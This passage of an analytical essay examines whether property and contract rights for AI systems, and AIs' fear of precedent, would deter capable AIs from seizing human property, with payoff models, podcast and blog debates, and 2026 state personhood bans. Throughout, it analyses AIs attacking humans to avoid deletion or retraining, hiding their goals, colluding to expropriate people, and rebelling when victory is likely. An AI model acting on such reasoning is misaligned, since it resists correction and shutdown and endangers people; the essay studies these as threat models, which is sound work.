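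All the parties were also human. The strong were more numerous, better armed or better organised, but they could still be shot in an ambush, and they needed food, wages and sleep. They often wanted workers, soldiers and tax collectors from the weaker side, although Georgia's planters had enslaved labour and Tasmania's graziers had convicts, and neither needed the people whose land they were taking. Each of the stronger groups included people who took the weaker side's part, such as Worcester in Georgia or Hastings's accusers in Parliament. The weaker side could learn the stronger side's language and law within a generation, as the Cherokee did. None of this need be true of a contest between people and an artificial agent, so writers on AI who cite these conquests as precedents are citing cases in which the weak had more to bargain with.

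## Whether many AIs would keep human property secure

Some writers think people could keep their property among AIs strong enough to take it, provided there were many such AIs. They argue that the AIs would need secure property in their dealings with one another, and that robbing humans would put that security at risk. The argument doesn't depend on the AIs liking humans, needing human workers or fearing human weapons.

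### Fear of being next

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) contains an early version of the idea. Hanson, an economist, had asked his students what sort of robots they would want, and most preferred weak ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. Experts at a workshop mostly thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of law. He compared humans among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to offer there and so mainly want inhabitants who will leave their savings alone, even if they agree on little else. He thought humans could live comfortably as long as the robots kept the peace with them by the same law they used among themselves.

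The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson gave his reason for expecting this, quoting an essay he had written in 1994 about digital copies of human minds. He argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they organised themselves, but blond people might be killed next week, and nobody could say where the killing would end. Each massacre makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone who joins in has more to fear afterwards. He added that a group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of such a plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

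Guive Assadi extends the argument in *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He claims that no complex economy works without secure property, so AIs that trade and invest will need it too. If a group of them seized everything humans own, every AI would become less sure of keeping its own holdings, and even those that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less. He concludes that AIs would leave human property alone even when taking it was easy, and even when human labour had become worthless and people lived entirely off what they owned. He wants AIs to have property of their own, as do Salib and Goldstein (2026), so that they would lose something if the system collapsed.

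Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and Alaska could not win a war against them. He grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason nobody proposes this is that it would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

He also points to War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview with him, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people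 who ran the factories and grew the grain, and a seizure from owners who produce nothing would not disrupt production in the same way.

Assadi denies that respect for property is a human instinct that AIs might lack. Among hunter-gatherers, he says, a skilled hunter must share his kill, and the group may ridicule, shun or eventually murder him if he refuses. If property arose later as a way to coordinate, agents without human instincts could use it for the same purpose. This conflicts with Gintis's view that attachment to one's possessions is older than law, although sharing meat is different from keeping a tool or a nest.

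### How much fear would be enough

The argument needs each AI to lose more from the precedent than it gains from the seizure. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's holdings are then 1/(1 − h) times as large as before. Let Δ be the increase in its chance of losing everything in some later seizure. If the AI wants to end up with as much as possible on average, it should leave human property alone when

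(1 − Δ)/(1 − h) < 1, which is the same as Δ > h.

| Humans' share of all wealth (h) | Gain to each AI from taking it | Added risk (Δ) needed to deter the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | more than 0.5 percentage points |
| 5% | 5.3% | more than 5 points |
| 20% | 25% | more than 20 points |
| 50% | 100% | more than 50 points |
| 90% | 900% | more than 90 points |

Alaska's property is worth well under 1% of American wealth, or about $3,000 for each American, so even a slight fear of being next outweighs what other Americans would gain by seizing it. But humans own almost everything now, so fear of being robbed later would deter an AI from joining a successful seizure today only if it thought that robbery was nearly certain.

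The prospect of economic damage helps protect human owners. If the seizure also destroys a fraction L of everyone's wealth, an AI should hold back when (1 − Δ)(1 − L) < 1 − h. With h at 20%, a 10-point rise in risk (Δ = 0.10) and a 15% loss of wealth (L = 0.15) are together enough to make holding back the better choice, though neither is enough alone.

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. If he is right, human owners will be in most danger while AIs are strong but not yet rich. Once humans hold only a few per cent of a much larger total wealth, a modest fear among AIs of the precedent set by seizing human property could protect it.

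### One AI, or several acting as one

An AI that faces no rivals has no use for property law. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways an AI could end up without rivals. One AI could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough. Several could build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Soares and Yudkowsky say it is hard to predict whether a dominant AI will emerge, but they think it unwise to rely on a plan that works only if AIs struggle to coordinate.

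If any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself counts as one AI, a million copies of one model might be a single agent, and an economy with a vast number of AIs might contain only a few independent parties. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to Hanson, argues that the number of independent parties matters because three agents with as much power as everyone else combined can arrange a takeover far more easily than millions of people could. It adds that having many powerless members of society needn't weaken the law, as long as there are too many powerful members for any faction of them to organise easily.

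Assadi doesn't think separate AIs would act as one merely because they were more rational than people. Rational parties still fail to reach bargains when they can't reveal their strength without giving up an advantage, or can't commit to keeping a promise. He told Filan that he saw no point in merging minds, but Soares and Yudkowsky argue that AIs could merge to end competition that uses up resources, much as rival companies sometimes do. The AIs would still have to agree on how much weight each one's goals get, and they might fight over that.

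Assadi grants that his argument fails if one AI can do everything it needs by itself. He told Filan that the chance of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining danger to a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, that quickly surpassed the rest of the economy.

### Taking eggs from a hen

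Even if many AIs need property law, they could have one under which humans own nothing, just as hens own nothing under human law. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's things. Neither would distrust the other for robbing humans, just as nobody who sees a man collecting eggs in his own barn concludes that he steals from his neighbours.

How much an AI's theft from humans reveals about its danger to other AIs depends on how common each kind of AI is. Suppose half of all AIs take from nobody, 40% take only from humans and 10% take from anyone they can. An AI that has robbed humans then has a 20% chance of being a danger to other AIs, compared with 10% for an AI chosen at random. If almost every AI robbed humans, doing so would reveal almost nothing, as with eggs. If no AI took only from humans, every AI that robbed them would also be a danger to other AIs.

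The comparison answers a worry about an individual thief's character, whereas Hanson worried that a majority that had organised one seizure could more easily organise another. A thief can take an egg alone, but to seize most human wealth, AIs would have to agree on the timing, the victims and the shares, and they could then use the same arrangement against others.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* accepts this reasoning but finds a weak point in it. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, and no other is as clear, the seizure can look like a special case that would naturally stop there. The boundary also makes the seizure easier to start, because each participant can guess which side the others will take without risky conversations. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, so that the line is hard to see, and warns against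 giving humans and robots separate legal systems.

Assadi believes this mixing will happen anyway. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but AIs have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. He expects firms to employ people and AIs side by side for a long time, with no single moment at which AI overtakes humanity. He asks why a conflict would then divide AIs from humans rather than one mixed coalition from another.

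Human owners can still be easy to identify when humans and AIs work together. A company's register of shareholders records who owns it, so a seizure could cancel the shares held by humans and leave the others intact. Funds that hold assets for humans and AIs together would be harder to separate. The protection therefore depends less on how many humans and AIs work together than on how closely their property is linked.

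### Owners who produce nothing

Filan doubted that the reasons for respecting property would cover people who contributed nothing. Property helps useful agents coordinate and gives them a reason to invest. If AIs did all the work, protecting human holdings would serve neither purpose. He also thought Alaska was a poor comparison, because his position is much more like an Alaskan's than an AI's is like a human's. AIs could protect every owner who still did useful work and take from the rest.

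Assadi answered that AIs would become useless too. He imagined three kinds, with the A's weakest, the B's in between and the C's strongest. The A's might still be useful when the others proposed to dispossess humans, but newer models would eventually replace them. The A's would then be idle owners themselves, so a rule that idle owners lose their property would be bad for them and for anyone else who expects to become idle.

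This fear may be more reasonable among AIs than among people, because each model has a name and a release date. "Everything before this version" would be as clear a boundary as "human", so the line between humans and AIs would not be the only natural place to stop. But the reply weakens if old models can upgrade themselves. An A that expected to become a C would have little reason to worry about what happens to A's. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade than people, because their makers could design them for it. Assadi thought people might be upgraded too.

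The argument also weakens if progress has a known end. The final generation would have no successors to fear, so it could rob the one before it. That earlier generation would expect to be robbed whatever it did, so it would gain nothing by sparing its own predecessors. By the same reasoning, respect for idle owners could unravel back to humans. Filan suggested that AIs might eventually reach a physical limit, though he thought this a remote possibility. Assadi replied that the best kind of AI might keep changing anyway, as fashions and ways of running companies do. Uncertainty about the end would also help, because each generation would then have some reason to maintain the rule for the next.

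Suppose instead that one group of AIs is sure it will always be the strongest. Assadi thought that dispossessing humans might still cause weaker AIs to strike or demand higher wages. If the strongest AIs own 60% of all wealth, the weaker ones 35% and humans 5%, taking the human share would make the strongest AIs about 8% richer. They would end up worse off than before if a strike then cost them more than about 7.7% of their enlarged wealth.

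Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs might also take the weaker ones' property and run copies of themselves on the captured machines. In the example, this would make them 67% richer, and only a loss of more than 40% would deter them. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their own computers first, since computers are easier to ruin than land. Filan expected valuable computers to be better protected, and neither thought the question was settled. Assadi also said that some jobs may always suit small, cheap models, so destroying the existing ones would mean having to build more.

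Humans might do some damage too. Assadi noted that insurgents often harm a stronger opponent even when they lose, and Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' equipment became, the more there would be to destroy. In the earlier notation, this damage is k, the harm a loser can do. To protect humans by itself, k would have to approach the value of everything they own.

Supporters of the argument often mention pensioners. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, notes that Americans with six-figure incomes give about 20% of their income to old people, mostly because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, and most taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that compassion could explain why people don't rob the elderly, so their safety is poor evidence for the strength of law.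 A critic commenting on Patel's post could think of few groups that had kept political power after losing economic power, and gave the European aristocracy as an example of a group that lost both.

Animals are a harder comparison for Assadi. Filan observed that fear that AIs will one day follow their example doesn't lead people to spare pigs. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anyone's rights either, and that most people have never considered the matter, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He said he might have to think again about being a vegetarian. Filan then mentioned that most people who work on AI risk, who certainly have considered it, still eat meat. This suggests that fear of setting a precedent may have little effect on conduct across a boundary as clear as the one between species, though people may also doubt that AIs would pay attention to what they eat.

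Assadi thinks the only reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so he compares them to Amazon, and humans to a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. Property can therefore be secure despite a huge difference in sophistication. However, Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either, and its courts would enforce his rights. With many AIs, other AIs would have to enforce human property rights, and Filan was asking whether they would bother.

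### The rule already in force

In the theory of conventions, any difference that both parties can see could settle a contest, and "human or AI" is about as easy to see as "owner or intruder". AIs could follow a rule that every owner keeps what they hold, or a rule that every AI does, and the theory favours neither. Under either rule, AIs would avoid the losses of fighting each other, and an AI that attacked another AI's holdings could expect resistance. Humans therefore can't argue that AIs need a convention that includes humans, only that such a convention is already in force and would be hard to change.

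That could still be a strong position. Suppose an AI gains V if it joins a seizure that succeeds, loses C to punishment if the seizure fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If p is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile only if

pV > (1 − p)C.

This is the inequality for a strong intruder, except that p is now the chance that enough others join instead of the chance of winning a fight. With V = 4 and C = 12, an AI should join only if it thinks the seizure is more than 75% likely to succeed. When nearly everyone expects the law to hold, p is close to zero and no AI joins. But if the winners would also punish those who had stayed loyal to the law, making them lose 12, the threshold falls to about 43%. The law can then collapse quickly once enough AIs expect it to.

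*Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that a clear boundary raises p in this calculation. Filan worried instead that expropriation could spread without anyone planning a general seizure. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of attempting some expropriation, but once one had tried, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries would be about 39%. Assadi agreed that this was a concern but thought that AIs might police each other to protect the whole system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

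An agent's benefit from keeping an existing property rule also depends on whether its own property relies on that rule. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a city whose founding laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that people would soon hold nearly all the power. The people lose nothing by ignoring the mice's title, because none of their own property depends on it. Assadi expects AIs to earn their wealth inside the human system, through contracts with human-owned firms and shares on human-run exchanges, so that an attack on human title would cast doubt on their own. If AIs kept separate accounts and courts for dealing with each other, human owners would be in a position more like that of the mice, because AIs could ignore human title with less risk to their own.

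AIs could also deprive humans of their property without breaking the convention of respecting ownership. If they controlled a legislature, they could tax each plot of land at the amount it would earn as a site for servers. AI owners would pay the tax out of income, while most human homeowners would have to sell. Because the tax would apply to everyone, it would give no AI a reason to fear losing its own property next.

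Property might also survive through inertia. In the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, one contributor suggested that money and ownership could outlast the arrival of superintelligence, partly because nobody would have time to change them during the transition. But the contributor assumed AIs that follow their makers' instructions, and thought it obvious that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. Institutional inertia would leave human laws unchanged, but it would not give AIs that ignored those laws any reason to obey them.

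### AIs that can inspect each other

AIs fear a precedent because they can't be sure what others will do next. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that AIs might remove this doubt by examining one another's minds. An AI that could confirm that its neighbour would never rob an AI could watch it rob humans without concern. In the earlier example, inspection would distinguish the 10% of AIs that take from anyone from the 40% that take only from humans, so an observer would learn nothing more from a theft. The AIs could also agree in advance to take only from humans, and check that everyone meant it. Δ would then be close to zero and would give human owners almost no protection.

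Where direct inspection is too hard, the supplement proposes that two AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to verify, or jointly build a third AI that both trust to represent them. Humans couldn't join such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them. The supplement presents these as possibilities and doesn't show that any would work.

Assadi discusses a similar device, a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. The same difficulty would arise between strong and weak AIs, which matters for Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. A C may be able to read an A's mind when the A cannot read the C's. The A would then be no more able than a human to verify the C's promises, so it would still have reason to fear a precedent.

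For now, such inspection is very limited. Assadi describes neural networks as opaque even to themselves, and doubts that sharing their weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, would let AIs make fully credible promises. Filan thought researchers understood the internals of AI models better than neuroscientists understand brains, but less well than he would like. An AI's developers can also keep records of its training, while nobody has comparable records for a person.

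Two AIs can already check whether they run on identical weights by comparing the files. If the weights match, each can expect the other to tend to act as it would in the same situation, but neither learns what either would do in a situation new to both. One AI might also show the other one set of weights and run a different set. Even so, copies of one model can trust each other more easily than unrelated models can, which is another reason to count them as one party.

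Inspection could help humans too, because an AI's developers have its weights, and better tools would help them find out whether it intended to respect human property rights. AIs that could verify promises could also promise one another to defend every owner, including humans. They would do so only if they had some reason to prefer that rule, and better inspection would make any rule they chose more secure.

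### The speed of progress

The speed at which AIs improve will partly determine how many independent AIs there are and how much they have invested in human institutions. AIs that improved gradually would have years to build up property under existing law, whereas one that suddenly leapt ahead would have no rivals worth trading with. Filan asked about two cases in between, a single AI that pulled ahead slowly and twenty that improved very fast together. Assadi thought both were worse than many AIs improving slowly but better than one improving fast, and had no firm view on which of the two was worse.

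The usual reason to expect a leap is that AIs could do the research that makes AIs better. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of cumulative research needs twice as much work as the last. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, they work 2^r times as fast after each doubling, because their software is 2^r times as efficient. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

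If the first doubling takes 10 months and r is 1.5, the next three take about 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and in the model an unlimited number of doublings fit into 34 months. If r is 0.7, the next three take about 12, 15 and 19 months, and progress slows down. Physical limits would stop the doublings in real research, but a run of ten or so could put one developer's AI far ahead.

Assadi thinks r in recent AI research is about as likely to be above 1 as below it. Estimates for other fields vary widely, with r between 2.5 and 5 for computer chips but typically below 1 for crop yields. The lowest and most reliable estimate he discusses comes from a chess program with a detailed record of its developers' changes. Recent AI research has had growing supplies of chips and data, but during a rapid software explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to produce all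 their own data. He therefore gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10% chance, which is his personal judgement and not an output of the model.

This estimate could hold even if AIs can do research. Assadi doubts only that research would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips and self-made data. If AIs took over a growing share of the work while companies were still adding chips, that wouldn't show whether r would stay above 1 without the new chips. A better test would be whether software kept improving as quickly once a developer's supply of chips stopped growing.

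A fast improvement in AI would also change the comparison between Δ and h. If AIs took only a year or two to become able to seize everything, humans would still own almost all of it, and the AIs would have had little time to acquire property. Each AI would have an enormous amount to gain and very little of its own for a later thief to take.

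## Property rights for AI systems as a protection for humans

An AI that owns nothing has no property to lose by rebelling. Several writers therefore propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue before they are strong enough to take what they want. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most detailed version in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They ask which rights for AIs would make humans safer, and leave aside whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

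The argument mainly concerns AIs of middling power, which might win a conflict with humanity but could also lose it. People can easily control anything weaker, and an AI that could overpower everyone without risk would have little reason to care about the law. The argument also assumes that the AI can plan and that its goals differ from what people want.

### Why each side would attack first

Under current law, the company that made an AI system owns it and may copy, retrain or delete it. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to use that power, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that can plan will foresee this and try to prevent it. Since police and governments would side with the owner, the AI also has a reason to disable them.

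The payoffs below are theirs, with the AI's listed first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

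The best reply to an attack is therefore to fight back, as it is in the Hawk-Dove game when V is greater than C. A convention about who gives way can't last if giving way means permanent defeat. Salib and Goldstein accept that one could also model the situation as a game of chicken, another name for Hawk-Dove. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. If the real situation is closer to Hawk-Dove, conflict without AI rights is less certain than they suggest.

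### Promises and protection from harm

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it. An agreement not to attack wouldn't help either. People usually keep contracts because a court can make them pay if they don't, but there would be no court if the AI overthrew humanity, and the AI couldn't sue if people deleted it.

Some philosophers want the law to protect AIs from deletion or forced changes to their goals, in case AIs can suffer. Salib and Goldstein ask whether such laws would also protect humans. Suppose that people keep exploiting AIs, but the law makes them treat obedient AIs somewhat better. An obedient AI then gets t instead of 0, and people get 5,000 − t. The AI will obey if t is more than 1,000, which is what it would get by fighting. People will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000, which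 means t must be less than 2,000.

In their example t is 1,500, and the outcome is peaceful only as long as people keep exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it to pursue its own goals, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

Small changes to the payoffs also remove this solution. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, t would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, so no amount of protection would work. Protection also transfers value from people to AIs, so the better people treat AIs, the more people would gain by breaking their promise. And if people expect AIs to become stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can. An AI that foresaw this would not rely on the promise.

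### Many small trades

Trade benefits both sides, so neither has to be generous. People own the computers that an AI needs, for instance, and the AI might be able to design a vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, while cheating an honest partner is worth 5. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the contract. Courts can handle a dispute over a vaccine even though they can't handle an uprising.

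Each trade earns each side 3, while a surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 but can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. They conclude that a long peace is worth more to both sides than an attack.

The model makes deterrence look easier than it is. In it, a party that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits, so only future trades could deter it. To be deterred, it would have to expect at least 1,667 more trades whenever it considered attacking.

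They also say that if the parties care less about later gains, it would generally just take more trades to make peace worthwhile. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. With these payoffs, no number of trades is enough unless the reduction is less than 0.06% per trade.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium. A party that trades with an attacker gets 0, and one that attacks back gets 1,000. Let W be what each side expects from lasting peace, and p the probability that the other side will attack. Trading is the better choice if

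(1 − p)W > 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p).

If W is 5,001, p must be below about 0.1%. The limit rises to 50% if W is 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, and to about 83% if W is 10,000. So trade has to be worth well over 5,000 before a nervous party would rely on it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs rights early, while people could still make them work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be convincing evidence that people intend to keep trading with AIs.

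An AI would need property rights as well as contract rights, since otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It would also need the right to sue for damage, because someone who could legally destroy it could dictate the terms of any deal. Corporations already have all three rights. The proposal would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private, and it leaves open whether they should have political rights such as voting.

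### Having something to lose

They argue that punishment can't deter an AI that expects deletion, citing the economist George Stigler's point that capital punishment leaves no heavier penalty to threaten. Grafen's desperado effect has the same structure, though they don't make this comparison. Like an intruder with no hope of finding a vacant territory, the AI gains nothing by holding back, so C, its cost of losing a fight, is close to zero. Property and trade could raise C by giving the AI something to lose.

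Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Assadi works for, makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs to develop goals of their own before they can overpower people. Because their owners could modify them or switch them off at any time, they would be in what he calls a desperate situation, and would try to escape, ask for freedom or hide what they wanted. If the law let them pursue their goals openly, they would have less reason to deceive anyone. He would combine this freedom with measures to keep AIs under control.

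His example is an AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, theft or fraud could lead people to switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips.

Barnett concedes that this fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, though he thinks few AIs would have such goals. AIs with ordinary goals and a good opportunity are a bigger problem. A critic commenting on his post imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. In that example, owning property would deter the AI only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

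The same reasoning applies to an open rebellion. Let P be the AI's own property, V what it could take from humans, and T the value of future trade with them, which a rebellion would end. If the AI obeys the law, it has P + T. If it rebels, it gets P + V with probability x and otherwise loses everything. It does better to obey if

P + T > x(P + V).

The table shows what this implies when all the property in the world is worth 100.

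| AI's property (P) | Humans' property (V) | Future trade (T) | AI obeys if its chance of winning (x) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | zero |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | below 0.05 |
| 5 | 95 | 20 | below 0.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | below 0.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | below 0.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | below 0.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | anything up to 1 |

An AI's property deters it from rebelling only because it might be defeated and lose that property. The condition can also be written as (1 − x)P + T > xV. As x, the AI's chance of winning, approaches 1, the property term (1 − x)P approaches zero. An AI that is certain to win keeps its own property and takes everyone else's, so its wealth gives it no reason to hold back. Trade can still restrain it, but only if future trade with humans is worth more than everything they own. An AI that could force people to work after its victory would lose even less by rebelling.

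Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable for a long time. Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task, including repairing its own servers. If it is short of computer chips, a chip running a repair robot can't also look for primes. It might do better to hire people, who don't need chips, and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine. If it is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

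War would also destroy some of the resources being fought over. They imagine a conflict that destroys 20% of all resources and in which each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them a little more. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72%, and humans could keep at most 28% in a division it would accept. If it is certain to win, they could keep at most 20%. Such a peace might leave people with much less than they own now. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs rebelled. This would raise k, the damage a loser can do, and might not harm people much.

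### Wages as a reason to align AIs

Assadi names two differences between his proposal and theirs. The first is that he relies on AIs' fear of being robbed next, so he doesn't assume they will want to hire people. If he is right, this fear can restrain even an AI that is certain to win.

The second concerns alignment, meaning how far an AI's goals match what people want. Salib and Goldstein take it as fixed, but Assadi expects wage rights to improve it. A company would then recover its costs only if the AI chose to share its wages, so it would want to train AIs that were willing to share. Suppose an AI costs 100 to train and run and earns 150. At present the company collects all 150. With wage rights, it would lose money unless the AI gave it at least 100 of that.

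This incentive is probably real, but it rewards something narrower than alignment with humanity. An AI could want to repay its maker and be indifferent to everyone else. A company might also have the AI sign a contract to repay its costs. The courts would then make the AI pay regardless of its goals, so the company would have less reason to shape them. Barnett adds that if alignment turns out to be easy, wage rights would cost people little, because aligned AIs could give their income away.

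### Wealth, copies and deals among AIs

A common worry is that property rights would help AIs become dangerous, because AIs could spend their earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. As an AI gets richer it has more to lose, but its chance of winning a rebellion may rise faster. In the table's terms, an AI that owns 5 and has a 4% chance of winning does better by obeying, even if it doesn't trade with humans. If it later owns 50 and has a 60% chance, it does better by rebelling.

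Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, the conflict would come straight away, so at worst rights delay it. They admit that the delay could hurt humans, who might have defeated the weaker AI and learned not to build another, but would have no hope against the stronger one. They argue that rights would also help the law prevent this, because an AI with property can pay fines. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to report how they use computing power. The fines would depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, even if the offence had done no harm yet.

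Their reply depends on conflict being almost certain without rights. If the AI would otherwise have stayed weak and obedient, granting it rights could create the danger.

They also consider the worry that rights granted too early would be hard to withdraw. They think people would unite to override those rights after a frightening attack. That seems likely, but an AI could predict it too. The more readily people would suspend its rights in a crisis, the less the rights would reassure it beforehand.

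AIs can also copy themselves as easily as people copy a file. Salib and Goldstein warn that AIs could soon outnumber humans by orders of magnitude and that copies might coordinate easily, which is why they oppose a right to replicate. Property law doesn't divide wealth by head, so new copies wouldn't automatically receive a share. But copying could help an AI avoid penalties, since it could keep its property in one copy and send another that owns nothing to commit a crime. A court could prevent this by treating all the copies as one owner, but it would have to identify them, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how to decide what counts as one AI.

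The critic of Barnett's post also argued that if AIs don't care about humans, they would all gain by agreeing to take what humans own, and that very capable AIs would manage to agree. People could try to buy them off, but on worse and worse terms as the AIs grew stronger. Barnett replied that extortion was possible, but that AIs would create so much wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. He also thought AIs would have less reason to remove people who no longer controlled much. Even if AIs did create that much wealth, it wouldn't follow that they would share it with humans.

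Barnett and the critic also disagreed about why laws work among people. The critic thought that most people follow norms without calculating whether doing so benefits them, so most police officers and judges are honest and can deal with the few who aren't. In a population of AIs that always calculated, someone would have to watch the enforcers too. Barnett thought that respect for property and contracts developed mostly through culture because it helped people cooperate, and that AIs facing the same problems would develop it as well.

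Assadi argues that refusing AIs rights could unite them against humans. If the law treats all AIs as property, they share a grievance and are clearly set apart from everyone else. He points to slave revolts such as Haiti's, which ended in 1804 with the first ruler of the independent country ordering the killing of the French who remained.

### The law in late 2026

Several American states have passed laws that rule out the proposal. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced bills or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

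Tennessee followed in 2026 with a bill that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The Senate passed it 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts it among four bans in force, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending at the end of June.

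The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude AI from the definition of a person in state law. According to AI Frontiers, recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would prevent an AI from owning property, marrying, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

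In March 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2. An Oklahoma bill summarised by BillTrack50 would deny personhood to AI systems, animals and features of the environment from 1 November 2026. It would leave existing corporations as they are, so the state would still recognise corporations as owners but not AI systems.

One practical argument for such bans is that an AI with legal personhood might bear the blame for harm that its maker would otherwise have to pay for. An interviewee in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* compares this to a parent company and its subsidiary, where the parent's liability depends on whether the two have kept their affairs properly separate. Salib and Goldstein would have AIs pay for the harm they cause, but that helps victims only if the AI has enough money, and a company could deploy an AI that has none.

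The state bans could conflict with federal policy, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called on states to stop regulating AI on their own. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Where no ban exists, courts might extend existing law to recognize AI personhood. Ehrett (2026) criticizes AI personhood in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* but thinks lawyers could make a plausible case for it by analogy with legal principles courts already accept.

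The bans probably have little effect on the behaviour of AIs that people can still switch off. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, AIs would need rights before they became strong enough to fight, and it may be hard to tell when they are about to. A state with a ban would have to repeal it before granting those rights, and a stronger AI that knew of the ban would have some reason to expect that people meant to keep treating it as property.

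## How AI agents have treated property and authorization so far

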